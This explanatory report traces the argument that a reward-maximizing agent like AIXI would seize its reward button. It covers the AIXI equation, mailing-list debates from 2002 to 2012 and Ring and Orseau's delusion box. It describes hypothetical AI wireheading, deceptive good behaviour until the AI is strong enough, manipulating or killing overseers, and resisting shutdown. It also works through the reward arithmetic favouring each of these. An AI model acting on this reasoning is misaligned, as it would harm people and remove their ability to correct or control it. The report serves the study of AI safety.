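# The argument that a reward-maximizing AI would seize its reward button: its history from AIXI to the 2022 paper, and its reception

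## Reward, AIXI and the steps of the argument

One argument in AI safety holds that a sufficiently capable reward-maximizing AI would take control of its reward signal and then stop people from taking control back. The reward signal is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent maximizes the total. People need some physical means of sending the signal, such as a button, a keyboard or a camera with scoring software, and this report calls any such means a reward button. The argument developed around AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It reached the general press in 2022, after Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne published a version in *AI Magazine*.

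### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from rewards. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes the setting as a loop. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with an observation and a reward. For a robot, the action might be moving an arm and the observation a camera image. The reward can be as crude as 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad".

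Formally, the reward is part of the agent's input, but the agent chooses its actions to maximize the total reward. Hutter singles out the reward because people will eventually be the agent's environment, and they need a way to dictate what counts as right and wrong.

Maximizing total reward leads an agent to plan ahead. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games with a reward of 1 for each win and nothing in between. An agent that maximized only its next reward would play very badly, because almost no single move earns a reward. It would still play badly with a finer reward that counted the pieces on the board. An agent that looks much further ahead than the length of a game will try to win as many games as possible, as fast as possible.

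The agent's horizon is how far ahead it looks. The simplest choice is a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. Another is to discount rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every cycle of delay. Hutter reads γ as the agent's chance of surviving each cycle, which gives a time scale of 1/(1−γ) cycles. An infinite horizon can cause problems. Suppose that a day of work gives a reward of 0, a day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and √*l* days of work in a row earn *l* days of holiday. An agent with 110 days to live does best by working for ten days and then taking a hundred days of holiday. An agent with no last day can always do better by working a little longer first, so it works forever and never receives any reward.

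### AIXI

If an agent knew exactly how its environment worked, choosing actions would be a matter of calculation. AIXI is Hutter's answer for an agent that does not know. It weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the simplest version in one line, where *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards and *k* is the current cycle:

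$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum ranges over programs *q*. Each program is a candidate model of the world that computes the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A program stays in the sum only if it reproduces the agent's whole history so far, so AIXI learns by dropping programs that predicted the last cycle wrongly.

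Each remaining program has a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. Hutter traces the scheme to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest. Ray Solomonoff combined the two ideas in a theory of prediction in the 1960s, and AIXI adds actions to that theory.

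The square bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. The alternating sums and maximums in front of it form a plan. Each sum uses the program weights to average over the environment's possible responses, and each maximum selects the best action given all the input received by then. They alternate because the agent and the environment take turns. A chess program similarly looks for its best move against the opponent's best reply, but AIXI averages over possible worlds instead of considering an opponent. The "arg max" at the far left picks the action for the current cycle. New input then arrives and the calculation starts again.

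AIXI is optimal only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simple ones weighing more. Another agent may do better in any single environment. Hutter's 2003 paper gives an example with two possible worlds. In each, one first action leads to "heaven", with reward 1 ever after, and the other leads to "hell", with reward 0 ever after. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can do well in both.

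No computer can run AIXI. Applying its rule exactly would require knowing whether each possible program reproduces the history, and no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish. In 2012 Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", which means that a machine could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, though without any sign that it has settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that this property holds for an agent that may fall short of the best expected reward by a small margin. Hutter also constructed a version with limits on program length and running time, but its computing time per cycle grows as 2 to the power of the length limit. At 100 bits that is a factor of about 10³⁰. Cruder approximations can run, and one learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and Pac-Man without knowing the rules beforehand.

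Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers have given several reasons to study it. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on machine intelligence and compare it to thermodynamics, which constrains engines without explaining how to build a modern one. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), note that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that this guarantee is useful for discussing the limits of computable agents. Muehlhauser and Hibbard, in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), value AIXI's precision. They describe it as the first model of general intelligent behavior specified completely enough to support formal arguments about what such agents would do.

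The idealization rules out the easy reply that a reward-maximizing agent would not be intelligent enough to notice a better plan. It does not settle how closely any real system resembles AIXI. A known oddity of the model is that AIXI stands outside the environment it reasons about. Ring and Orseau relaxed this assumption, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with an agent inside its world.

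### The five steps

The bracket in AIXI's equation adds up rewards received, but contains no term for the task people had in mind when they chose the rewards. The full argument, which starts from that omission, is as follows.

1. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected total of the reward signal.
2. It comes to model the signal as the output of a physical process that it can affect.
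3. Controlling that process yields more reward than doing the task.
4. People could take control back, so stopping them, and gathering resources to keep doing so, raises expected reward further.
5. The agent is able to do it.

Step 1 holds for AIXI by definition, but whether it holds for a system trained with rewards is a contested empirical question.

Step 2 departs from the usual textbook picture. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* starts from an agent that observes the state of its environment and receives rewards, which makes it easy to take the source of those rewards for granted. The course notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* state the convention explicitly: the reward is computed outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to change that computation arbitrarily, because it defines the task. This convention is sensible for stating a problem, but it may be false of a physical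 machine, since the button, the cable and the computer that stores the score are objects like any others. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot presses a button whenever the floor is clean. Some programs in AIXI's sum compute the reward from the state of the floor, and others compute it from the position of the button. Both kinds fit the history until somebody accidentally leans on the button while the floor is dirty. After that, the programs that tie reward strictly to clean floors no longer fit the history and drop out of the sum.

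Whether step 3 holds depends on how much reward the robot earns by cleaning, how long it takes to get hold of the button, and how long the horizon is. Suppose cleaning earns an average of 0.6 per step, while getting hold of the button takes 50 steps with no reward, after which the robot can give itself 1 at every step. Over *h* steps it collects 0.6*h* by cleaning and *h* − 50 by going for the button, so the button yields more if the horizon is longer than 125 steps. If cleaning already earned 1 at every step, the robot would gain nothing by seizing the button.

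An agent that goes through steps 1 to 3 is wireheading, which means it gets reward by acting on the reward signal itself instead of doing the task the signal was meant to measure. The word recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to activate a wire connected to the reward circuitry of their brains. Muehlhauser and Hibbard write that the rats pressed the lever repeatedly and neglected to eat, and they compare this behavior to that of people who take addictive narcotics.

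Wireheading alone is a fairly harmless failure. The rats did nothing to the experimenters, and a robot that only holds down its own button is useless, so its owner will switch it off. Nothing in the first three steps gives the robot a reason to prevent that. The argument needs the other two steps as well to reach takeover, in which an agent that controls its reward signal removes people's power to interfere with it.

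### The arithmetic of defending a reward

Step 4 rests on a simple sum. Let the agent control its button and receive 1 at every step, without discounting. At each step there is a chance *p* that people take the button back, and after that the agent receives nothing. The expected total is

$$1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{p}$$

If the agent has a 1% chance of losing control at each step, the expected total is about 100. If it can reduce that chance to 0.01%, the total rises to about 10,000. This is the same formula as Hutter's time scale 1/(1−γ), with γ as the chance of surviving a cycle. These figures, like those in the table below, are hypothetical examples.

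| Chance of losing control per step | Total, no discounting | Total, γ = 0.99 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50.3 | 9.17 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99.0 | 9.99 |

Without discounting, every tenfold cut in the risk multiplies the expected total reward by ten, so reducing the risk further is always worthwhile. Each cut presumably takes more equipment, energy or knowledge of what people are planning than the last, which gives the agent a reason to keep gathering resources. It would do better to go up to about 458 steps without reward, still facing the 1% risk at each step, than to carry on as before, if doing so cut the risk to 0.01% afterwards.

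The size of the gain depends heavily on the discount factor γ. With γ at 0.99, the same improvement in safety roughly doubles the total, but with γ at 0.9 it adds about 9%, which even a modest loss of reward would cancel. Step 4 is therefore strong only for an agent that looks far ahead. Hutter's preferred version of AIXI does, because the discount he favored in the 2003 paper gives it an effective horizon that grows faster than any computable function.

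The calculation also depends on people being likely to intervene and on their intervention reducing the agent's reward. Even then, the agent would choose whatever lowers the risk with the least loss of reward, which could be hiding the tampering or keeping everyone content rather than using force. Hutter mentioned that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers. Daniel Dewey, whose work Muehlhauser and Hibbard summarize, concluded that an agent dependent on rewards from human users would seek to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

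Step 5 does not follow from intelligence alone. AIXI has unlimited computation, but it begins with almost no knowledge of the world, and Hutter remarks that an AIXI robot without a teacher would run out of battery. It can also act only through the outputs its builders connect. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind even a superintelligence: experiments take time, building things takes energy, and incomplete information restricts what any agent can predict or control. How much these limits would help prevent a takeover depends on how much power one would require, and the sum above has no term for that power.

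The robot's ability also affects step 3. Suppose the cleaning robot has 1,000 steps left, earns a reward of 0.6 for each, and could seize the button immediately without giving up any reward to do so. If its owner would then have a 10% chance per step of taking the button back, and would never reward the robot again after that, seizing the button is worth about 10 and cleaning is worth 600. A robot that foresees this keeps cleaning. Once it can keep the chance of losing the button below about 0.11% per step, seizing it yields more reward than cleaning. Until then, the owner sees no warning in the robot's behavior.

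## Early warnings about AIXI and Hutter's response, 2003 to 2012

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of such systems. Goertzel was developing an AGI system called Novamente. He expected to learn how to make an AI moral by raising a young one, giving it feedback and correcting his own ideas along the way. He was not sure an informal theory of AI morality would be enough all the way through, but he thought he needed experience with working systems before he could tell.

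Yudkowsky replied that the experience could mislead him. Suppose a programmer builds an entirely selfish AI and teaches it that cooperating with people serves its interests. While the AI is young, it cooperates because it depends on the programmer for information and the programmer can punish it, so the programmer's theory looks correct. But the programmer has overlooked that a superintelligence would gain more from turning people into computing material than from trading with them, and has wrongly assumed that the AI's intelligence will grow at a steady rate. Once the AI understands this, it has a reason to keep behaving well until it no longer needs to. In Yudkowsky's story, it offers to design a better antibiotic if it may experiment with protein synthesis, and a year later it has converted the solar system into hardware. He called this kind of failure silent because the programmer sees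 only good behavior until it is too late. The cleaning robot that keeps cleaning until it can hold on to its button fails in the same way on a smaller scale.

### AIXI as an acid test

Stories like this are easy to dismiss, because a developer can always reply that their own system would have some feature that prevents the failure. Yudkowsky complained that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had done this by appealing to "temporal credit assignment", the procedure by which a learning system works out which of its earlier actions earned a later reward. Nobody can make that reply about AIXI, because a single equation determines what it does. Yudkowsky therefore called it an "acid test" for intuitions about safety. Anyone who believes that rewarding good behavior produces a good AI can apply that method to AIXI and work out, at least in outline, what would happen.

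He challenged Goertzel to say what he would conclude if shown that his training strategy, practised on AIXI, would wipe out humanity, and he had not seen it coming. Would he count that as a "practice loss" and accept that he was not yet ready to build an AI more capable than people? Goertzel answered that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that whatever he missed in a few spare moments was little evidence about a system his team understood far better.

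Yudkowsky clearly expected to win, but his message contains no demonstration. Goertzel's answer also has some force, because a failure in AIXI carries over to Novamente only if Novamente, too, picks its actions to maximize a reward signal, which is step 1 of the argument. The failure would refute the more general belief that good feedback is enough for every system. Goertzel accepted that a silent catastrophe could happen, but said he had not seen even a rough estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could formally prove such an outcome, because it depended on the mistakes people tend to make. He relied instead on his view that every error about AI morality he had come across could lead to this type of failure.

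In the same discussion, Yudkowsky made another claim about AIXI, separate from the one about safety. He said that people can easily get the maximum reward on a certain class of problems, while AIXI-tl, Hutter's version with limits on program length and running time, cannot. Shane Legg, another member of the list, guessed that Yudkowsky had Gödel's theorem in mind and proposed quizzing AIXI-tl on mathematical statements that a given system of axioms cannot prove. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that AIXI-tl would learn from its wrong answers and would probably beat people at such a quiz.

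His objection concerned cooperation problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Two identical players with identical information must make the same choice, so they earn more by cooperating. He argued that AIXI-tl would defect anyway, because it would not recognize that the other player's reasoning matches its own.

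Yudkowsky said that AIXI-tl's poor play in the Prisoner's Dilemma had nothing to do with Friendliness, his word for an AI being reliably good for people. Playing poorly would mean that AIXI-tl missed rewards it could have had. The safety worry is that AIXI would get its rewards in a way that people would regret, and that worry would be just as serious if AIXI-tl played perfectly. Years later, when a forum user asked where to find Yudkowsky's planned critique of AIXI, another user could offer only the 2003 posts on cooperation.

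### Who judges the agent

The safety objection was slightly older than the 2003 thread. In April 2002 Hutter invited members of another mailing list to discuss his model, and the computer engineer Wei Dai replied the next day. Dai (2002), in *Re: decision theory papers*, observed that AIXI's real goals are encoded in its environment, because the environment sends the rewards. Something in the environment has to judge whether the agent has achieved what people wanted. Unless the judge is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in the judging and collect rewards without achieving anything. Dai gave drug abuse as an example. He added that assuming a sufficiently intelligent judge only moves the problem elsewhere.

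Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent and defining its objectives over the state of the world, including parts the agent never observes. He argued that one could not otherwise explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected the mathematics to be very difficult, and Hibbard did not publish a similar proposal until about ten years later. Dai later recalled that Hutter had not responded to his message.

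Dai's objection goes as far as step 3. His agent exploits the judge because that is easier than doing the task. He did not discuss what the agent would do if people tried to stop it.

In October 2004 Dai raised the matter again, this time about the Gödel machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Hutter's colleague at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, had designed it as a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Dai warned that somebody might define the utility carelessly, and that Schmidhuber had inherited this problem from AIXI without addressing it. In *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) agreed that this was, in brief, the whole problem of Friendly AI, but he thought it unfair to blame Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine.

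Three months later, Yudkowsky (2005) described in *Technical definitions of FAI* what an agent like AIXI would do after it had control of its reward. He was looking for an invariant, a property that a self-improving AI would provably keep through every rewrite of its own code. Suppose designers proved that a self-improving version of AIXI would always maximize its "reward channel". The AI might still change what that term refers to, from the big green button attached to it to an internal counter that it can easily increase. The theorem would still be true but useless.

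Yudkowsky then supposed that everything worked exactly as Hutter had specified. In that case, he argued, AIXI would reshape everything its actions could ever physically affect (its future light cone) to make it as likely as possible that its reward channel stayed at its maximum, without regard for anything else, including human lives.

The counter scenario is a case of wireheading. It requires a modified AIXI, because Hutter's original is outside its environment and has no code to rewrite. The light cone scenario requires no modification. It is also the first of these warnings to contain step 4 in full, since the agent already has its reward and acts to raise the probability of keeping it. The agent's calculation leaves out human lives because AIXI's equation has no term for them. Yudkowsky stated this result in one sentence without deriving it, and he assumed that the agent would be able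 to do all this (step 5).

### The debate with Hibbard

Hibbard thought rewards were the solution. In a December 2002 message, which Yudkowsky (2002) quoted in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, he wrote that the key to human safety was to control the values that reinforce a machine's learning. In 2003 he criticized the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. He warned that corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments AIs that valued political and military power. He argued that only regulation backed by a strong public movement could make these AIs protect everybody's interests.

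Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that people who fought over an AI's values were fighting over who got to commit suicide, because the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". In terms of a reward button, Hibbard was worried about who would hold it, while Yudkowsky doubted that holding it would give anyone control.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard took up the argument again in June 2006, after Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. In the chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

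Yudkowsky would have preferred to use AIXI as his example. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he told Hibbard that AIXI would have been a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but that introducing it would have taken far too much space and that most AI academics had trouble understanding it. He used Hibbard's idea instead because Hibbard had published it in a peer-reviewed journal.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's example was absurd because it required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. Even the simple neural networks of the time could learn the difference.

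In his email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing discriminating from classifying. He agreed that a superintelligence could discriminate between a smiley and a smiling person, since any two images that are not identical can be told apart by comparing them. But it could not classify them by comparison alone, because nothing in an image shows whether it belongs with the good examples. In his example, the training data has three human smiles as good examples and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad ones. The grown-up AI then encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three smileys, some galaxies and some nanofactories. One rule that fits the training data picks out only the two human smiles, while another that fits equally well also picks out the three smileys. More computing power does not help the AI choose between the rules, because the missing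 information is about what the programmers wanted.

He had explained a few days earlier that a young AI cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to mark one as a bad example. By the time it can make them, the vast number of smileys far outweighs the programmers' frowns.

On 15 June 2006, Hibbard replied that people do supply the missing information. He argued that they agree almost unanimously on what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. In 2004 he had already replaced hard-wired recognition with two learning processes. One would learn to recognize people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn to make them happy. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, arguing that the machine could now fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good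 job!"

I think Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails once we distinguish classifying from discriminating, because a machine can know that people would object and still have no reason to care.

His claim that more training data would exclude the smileys was better supported. The speakers are harder to exclude this way. If the reward is people's agreement, the machine can gain by changing how it gets that agreement, even if it becomes better at recognizing human beings.

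Six years later Hibbard found an error of this kind in his own proposal. He wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that an AI rewarded for people's "long-term life satisfaction" would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This could happen even if the AI recognized satisfaction perfectly, so the dispute about smileys had largely missed the problem. Hibbard still rejected the smiley argument and called it moot. For the general problem he cited Daniel Dewey and page 239 of a book by Hutter.

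His admission covers step 3, because altering people yields more reward than serving them as they are. He did not say the AI would fight anybody for control. It might not need to, since people it has made easy to satisfy may no longer want to intervene.

### Hutter's comparison with hard drugs

The page Hibbard cited is from a passage in Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) that begins on page 238. Hutter first considers agents that receive their rewards from people, and warns that they might manipulate or threaten their teachers. He calls this a "general sociological problem" that is not specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate them. Tim Tyler, who wrote and made videos about AIXI, later replied that if pure reinforcement learners cause this problem, people should not build them.

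Hutter then considers cases with no humans to manipulate, such as when the rewards serve the agent's survival. Here, he writes, AIXI may hack directly into its reward feedback. But this is unlikely to help it survive in the long term, so AIXI "will probably resist this kind of manipulation", much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the catastrophic consequences.

The reassurance therefore does not cover a button that humans control. In that case, Hutter predicted that the agent would use manipulation or threats, which amounts to step 3 and the beginning of step 4.

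Even in the case Hutter had in mind, the comparison depends on how much AIXI values survival. Its equation has no separate term for staying alive. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later noted that the probabilities AIXI assigns can add up to less than 1, and interpreted the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its probability of death. If a dead agent receives nothing and rewards are never negative, survival matters to AIXI as a way of collecting more reward.

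A hypothetical example shows when Hutter's conclusion holds. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task and has a 0.1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. Without discounting, its expected total is 600. If it hacks its reward, it receives 1 per step. If it then neglects its maintenance, as an addict might, and the chance of breaking down rises to 1%, its expected total falls to 100, so it does better not to hack. But if it keeps up its maintenance after hacking, the chance stays at 0.1% and the total is 1,000. Hacking gives the higher total whenever the robot can keep the chance of a breakdown below about 0.17% per step.

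In 2011, Ring and Orseau answered the drug comparison by saying that the agent's reasoning is not impaired. A drug can damage the judgment a person needs to stay alive, but AIXI keeps calculating the best plan for all its remaining steps, however high its present reward. Tyler thought AIXI would be inclined to seize control of its reward and make sure nobody got in the way, unlike an addict who neglects himself. Dai agreed with Tyler's rebuttal of Hutter.

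People also refuse drugs for reasons that have little to do with survival. They care about their work or their children and expect that addiction would make them care less. AIXI has no comparable reason, because it maximizes only the reward.

Hutter's view has some merit if the reward signal is the agent's only warning of damage, as pain sometimes is for people, because fixing the signal at its maximum then removes information that the agent needs. An agent with other sensors would lose much less. Tyler also reported that Hutter, answering questions at a conference in 2010, said he could prove that AIXI would not wirehead in some cases, though not in all. This fits the example above, where the answer depends on the numbers.

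In a 2011 online exchange with Tim Tyler, Curt Welch said he could think of many ways to reduce the impact of wireheading but no way to create intelligence without any potential for it. Hutter's published position later moved closer to his critics' position. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper he co-authored, attributes to AIXI an "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and cites Ring and Orseau.

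### The disputed concession

In 2012, replying to Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky described Hutter as a rare exception among AI researchers. He wrote that Hutter had specified his model so precisely that, after some discussion with the institute's staff, Hutter realized that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". If so, this would have been a notable success for the acid test of 2003, since Hutter would have used his own formalism to see the danger in his design.

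A forum user who knew Hutter slightly found the claim hard to believe and asked those involved. Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He recommended his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?* for a discussion of AIXI and the singularity, and said he had no time for debates on blogs.

Carl Shulman, who had written that Yudkowsky's argument "convinced the AIXI originators", remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit some years before. Yudkowsky was talking to Schmidhuber, who at first resisted the argument and later agreed. The forum user originally thought this was about Hutter, and apologized for the mistake when he published the correspondence.

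Yudkowsky supported the publication. He said he had noticed a tendency in Hutter to "unconvince himself" of things, and that people often believe they have always held their present opinions. He also said that he might have misremembered the conversation himself. But he strongly recalled Hutter responding to the concern by inventing an equation for a variant of AIXI that discounted future rewards extremely steeply. This agent would sit in its box pressing its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky proposed a recorded conversation with Hutter, with no blame on either side.

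These documents show that Yudkowsky made the claim and that Hutter denied it when asked, but not what Hutter said in the original conversation, because nobody produced notes or a recording of it. Shulman's recollection is evidence only about Schmidhuber. Hutter's denial fits his 2005 book, where he wrote of threats rather than killing and qualified his predictions with "may" and "probably", but the book cannot settle what he said in private at another time. His website has a page of mailing-list discussion, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, so he evidently followed some of what people wrote about his model, but the page is not evidence that he accepted the argument about the button.

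Even if the equation were found, the steeply discounted agent would not settle the matter either, because someone can design a safeguard against a possible danger without believing it is certain.

The variant shows how a steep discount affects step 4. Suppose that each step lasts a second and that the agent halves the value of a reward for every second of delay. With a constant reward, everything more than five seconds away makes up 1/32 of the total, or about 3%, while the first second alone makes up half. An agent that already holds its button therefore has almost nothing to gain from building defenses. But it would also be nearly useless for work, since a reward for a chess win 40 seconds away would be worth about a trillionth of an immediate one. It could still harm people nearby, because a person who reaches for the button threatens its reward within those five seconds.

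### The brick on the button

The best-known image of AIXI's takeover comes from a talk by a speaker known as Roko. In the talk, AIXI gets rid of all the humans, then "gets a brick, and puts it on the reward button". A forum user at first credited the line to Yudkowsky, then looked it up and corrected himself.

In this image, the agent removes people before it wireheads, a step missing from the comparison with laboratory rats and their levers. The image is misleading in one respect, because a brick cannot repair the power supply or guard against an earthquake, while an agent that does not discount future rewards would keep reducing such risks after everyone was gone. Yudkowsky's sentence about the light cone describes this better.

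Forum users also disputed whether the agent would kill people or just leave with the button. Either outcome is consistent with the argument, because under step 4 the agent chooses whichever plan gives the highest expected reward. Suppose that leaving reduces the chance of losing the button to 0.1% per step, and that a successful attack on people reduces it to 0.01%, while a failed attack ends all reward. Without discounting, leaving yields an average of 1,000 steps of reward and a successful attack 10,000, so the agent attacks if its chance of success is above 10%. With a discount factor of 0.99 it needs a chance of about 92%, and with 0.9 more than 99%. An agent that gives more weight to future reward will therefore accept a riskier attack. These figures assume that people remain a threat after the agent has left. If they could not follow it, or did not want the button back, it would have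 little reason to harm them.

A punishment button makes it easier to picture how AIXI would learn that people affect its reward. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a trainer who uses one to punish AIXI for approaching the edge of a cliff. AIXI notices that the trainer's hands move toward the button before each punishment and suspects that without the hands there would be no punishment. It can test this by approaching the cliff when nobody is watching, and it finds that it was right. The experiment requires no violence, but it gives AIXI evidence that it does better when people are absent.

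Training might delay AIXI from seizing the button. People could punish it severely whenever it started to explore ways of reaching the button, and deceive it about what it would find there. AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploring to increase its reward, and it is not guaranteed to eventually find the best strategy in every environment. An AIXI specialist who made this case anonymously thought that such methods could work indefinitely in principle but might be very hard to keep up in practice.

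In 2012 a sceptic on the forum complained that Yudkowsky had had nine years to prove mathematically that AIXI would do something evil. Another user replied that a proof would need a formal statement of what people want, which is the unsolved problem of Friendly AI. That is true of a proof that AIXI is bad for people in general. But to prove that it would seize its button, one only needs to describe precisely a world with a button in it and compare the rewards that AIXI expects from seizing the button and from leaving it alone. The warnings of 2002 to 2005 did not include such a comparison.

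## Ring and Orseau's delusion box, 2011

Ring and Orseau published a paper in August 2011 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California. They described a world in which an agent can choose its own input, and worked out when the agent expects more reward from doing so than from leaving its input alone. In the second half of the paper, the world can also rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions in that world, an agent built to collect reward behaves exactly like one built only to survive.

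### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau replaced the reward in AIXI's equation with a utility function *u*, which gives a number to every possible history *h* of actions and observations. A horizon function *w* sets how much the utility of a later step counts at the present time *t*. The agent picks the action with the highest value, where

$$v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_a v_t(ha),\qquad v_t(ha)=\sum_o \rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

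As in AIXI's equation, maximums over actions alternate with averages over the observations *o* that might follow, here weighted by the agent's probabilities ρ. Different choices of *u* and *w* give different universal agents (AIXI and its variants), and Ring and Orseau compare four.

| Agent | Utility of a step | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward received, from 0 to 1 | All steps up to a fixed limit count equally |
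| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of its next input, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed limit count equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the less probable its history was in advance | Only one step counts, a fixed distance ahead |

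AIXI is the reward-seeking agent with probabilities that favor short programs.

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which Ring and Orseau call the inner environment. The box applies a function to every observation before it reaches the agent, and the agent chooses that function. Each of the agent's actions therefore has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. In the cleaning robot example, the camera image and the owner's score would both pass through the box, and the robot could program the box to show a score of 1 whatever the owner had entered.

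Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any shortcut of this sort, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward. They thought an intelligent agent in the real world would probably find one, because it would have a great deal of control over its immediate surroundings, including its own inputs.

### When the reward-seeking agent uses the box

Statement 1 of the paper is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let *r* be its average reward per step if it leaves the box alone. The argument compares a lower bound on the value of using the box with an upper bound on the value of not using it:

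$$P\cdot 1 \;>\; P\cdot r+(1-P)\cdot 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

On the left, the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, the agent gets 1 at every step. If it does not, the agent might get nothing, so this possibility adds 0. On the right, the agent ignores the box. If the box exists, the agent gets *r*. If it does not, the agent might get the maximum reward, so this possibility adds 1.

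An agent that receives no reward without the box uses it once *P* exceeds 1/2. The threshold rises to 1/1.4, or about 0.71, for an agent that receives *r* = 0.6 per step without the box, and to 1/1.1, or about 0.91, at *r* = 0.9. It approaches 1 as *r* does, because the box then adds almost nothing.

Both bounds assume the worst case for the box, so the formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches, and it would usually switch earlier. Suppose the robot earns 0.6 by cleaning, whether or not a box exists, and 0.5 while trying to program a box that is not there. Trying is then worth *P* + 0.5(1 − *P*), which exceeds 0.6 when *P* is above 0.2. If the robot loses no reward by trying, any probability above zero is enough.

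The formula contains no time because Ring and Orseau's box works immediately. The robot in the first section needed 50 steps without reward to reach its button. If it has 500 steps left, the delay reduces the value of success by a tenth, and the threshold for a robot that earns 0.6 rises from 0.71 to about 0.77. With 125 steps left, the threshold reaches 1, the break-even point in the earlier example. Step 3 of the argument, that controlling the signal yields more reward than doing the task, is therefore largely built into Ring and Orseau's set-up. Their paper adds an account of how sure an agent must be before it acts.

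In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard restated the argument and pointed out that it holds for any way of assigning probabilities to programs, not just AIXI's, provided that *P* gets high enough. Ring and Orseau also remark in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not prevent the agent from using the box, which supports Dai's 2004 complaint about that design.

Step 2 is the separate claim that *P* does get high enough. The agent does not know at the start that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored its world and that its estimate of *P* is as high as the argument needs. Hibbard writes that exploring can bring *P* arbitrarily close to 1, but an agent that can learn something by exploring may still choose not to.

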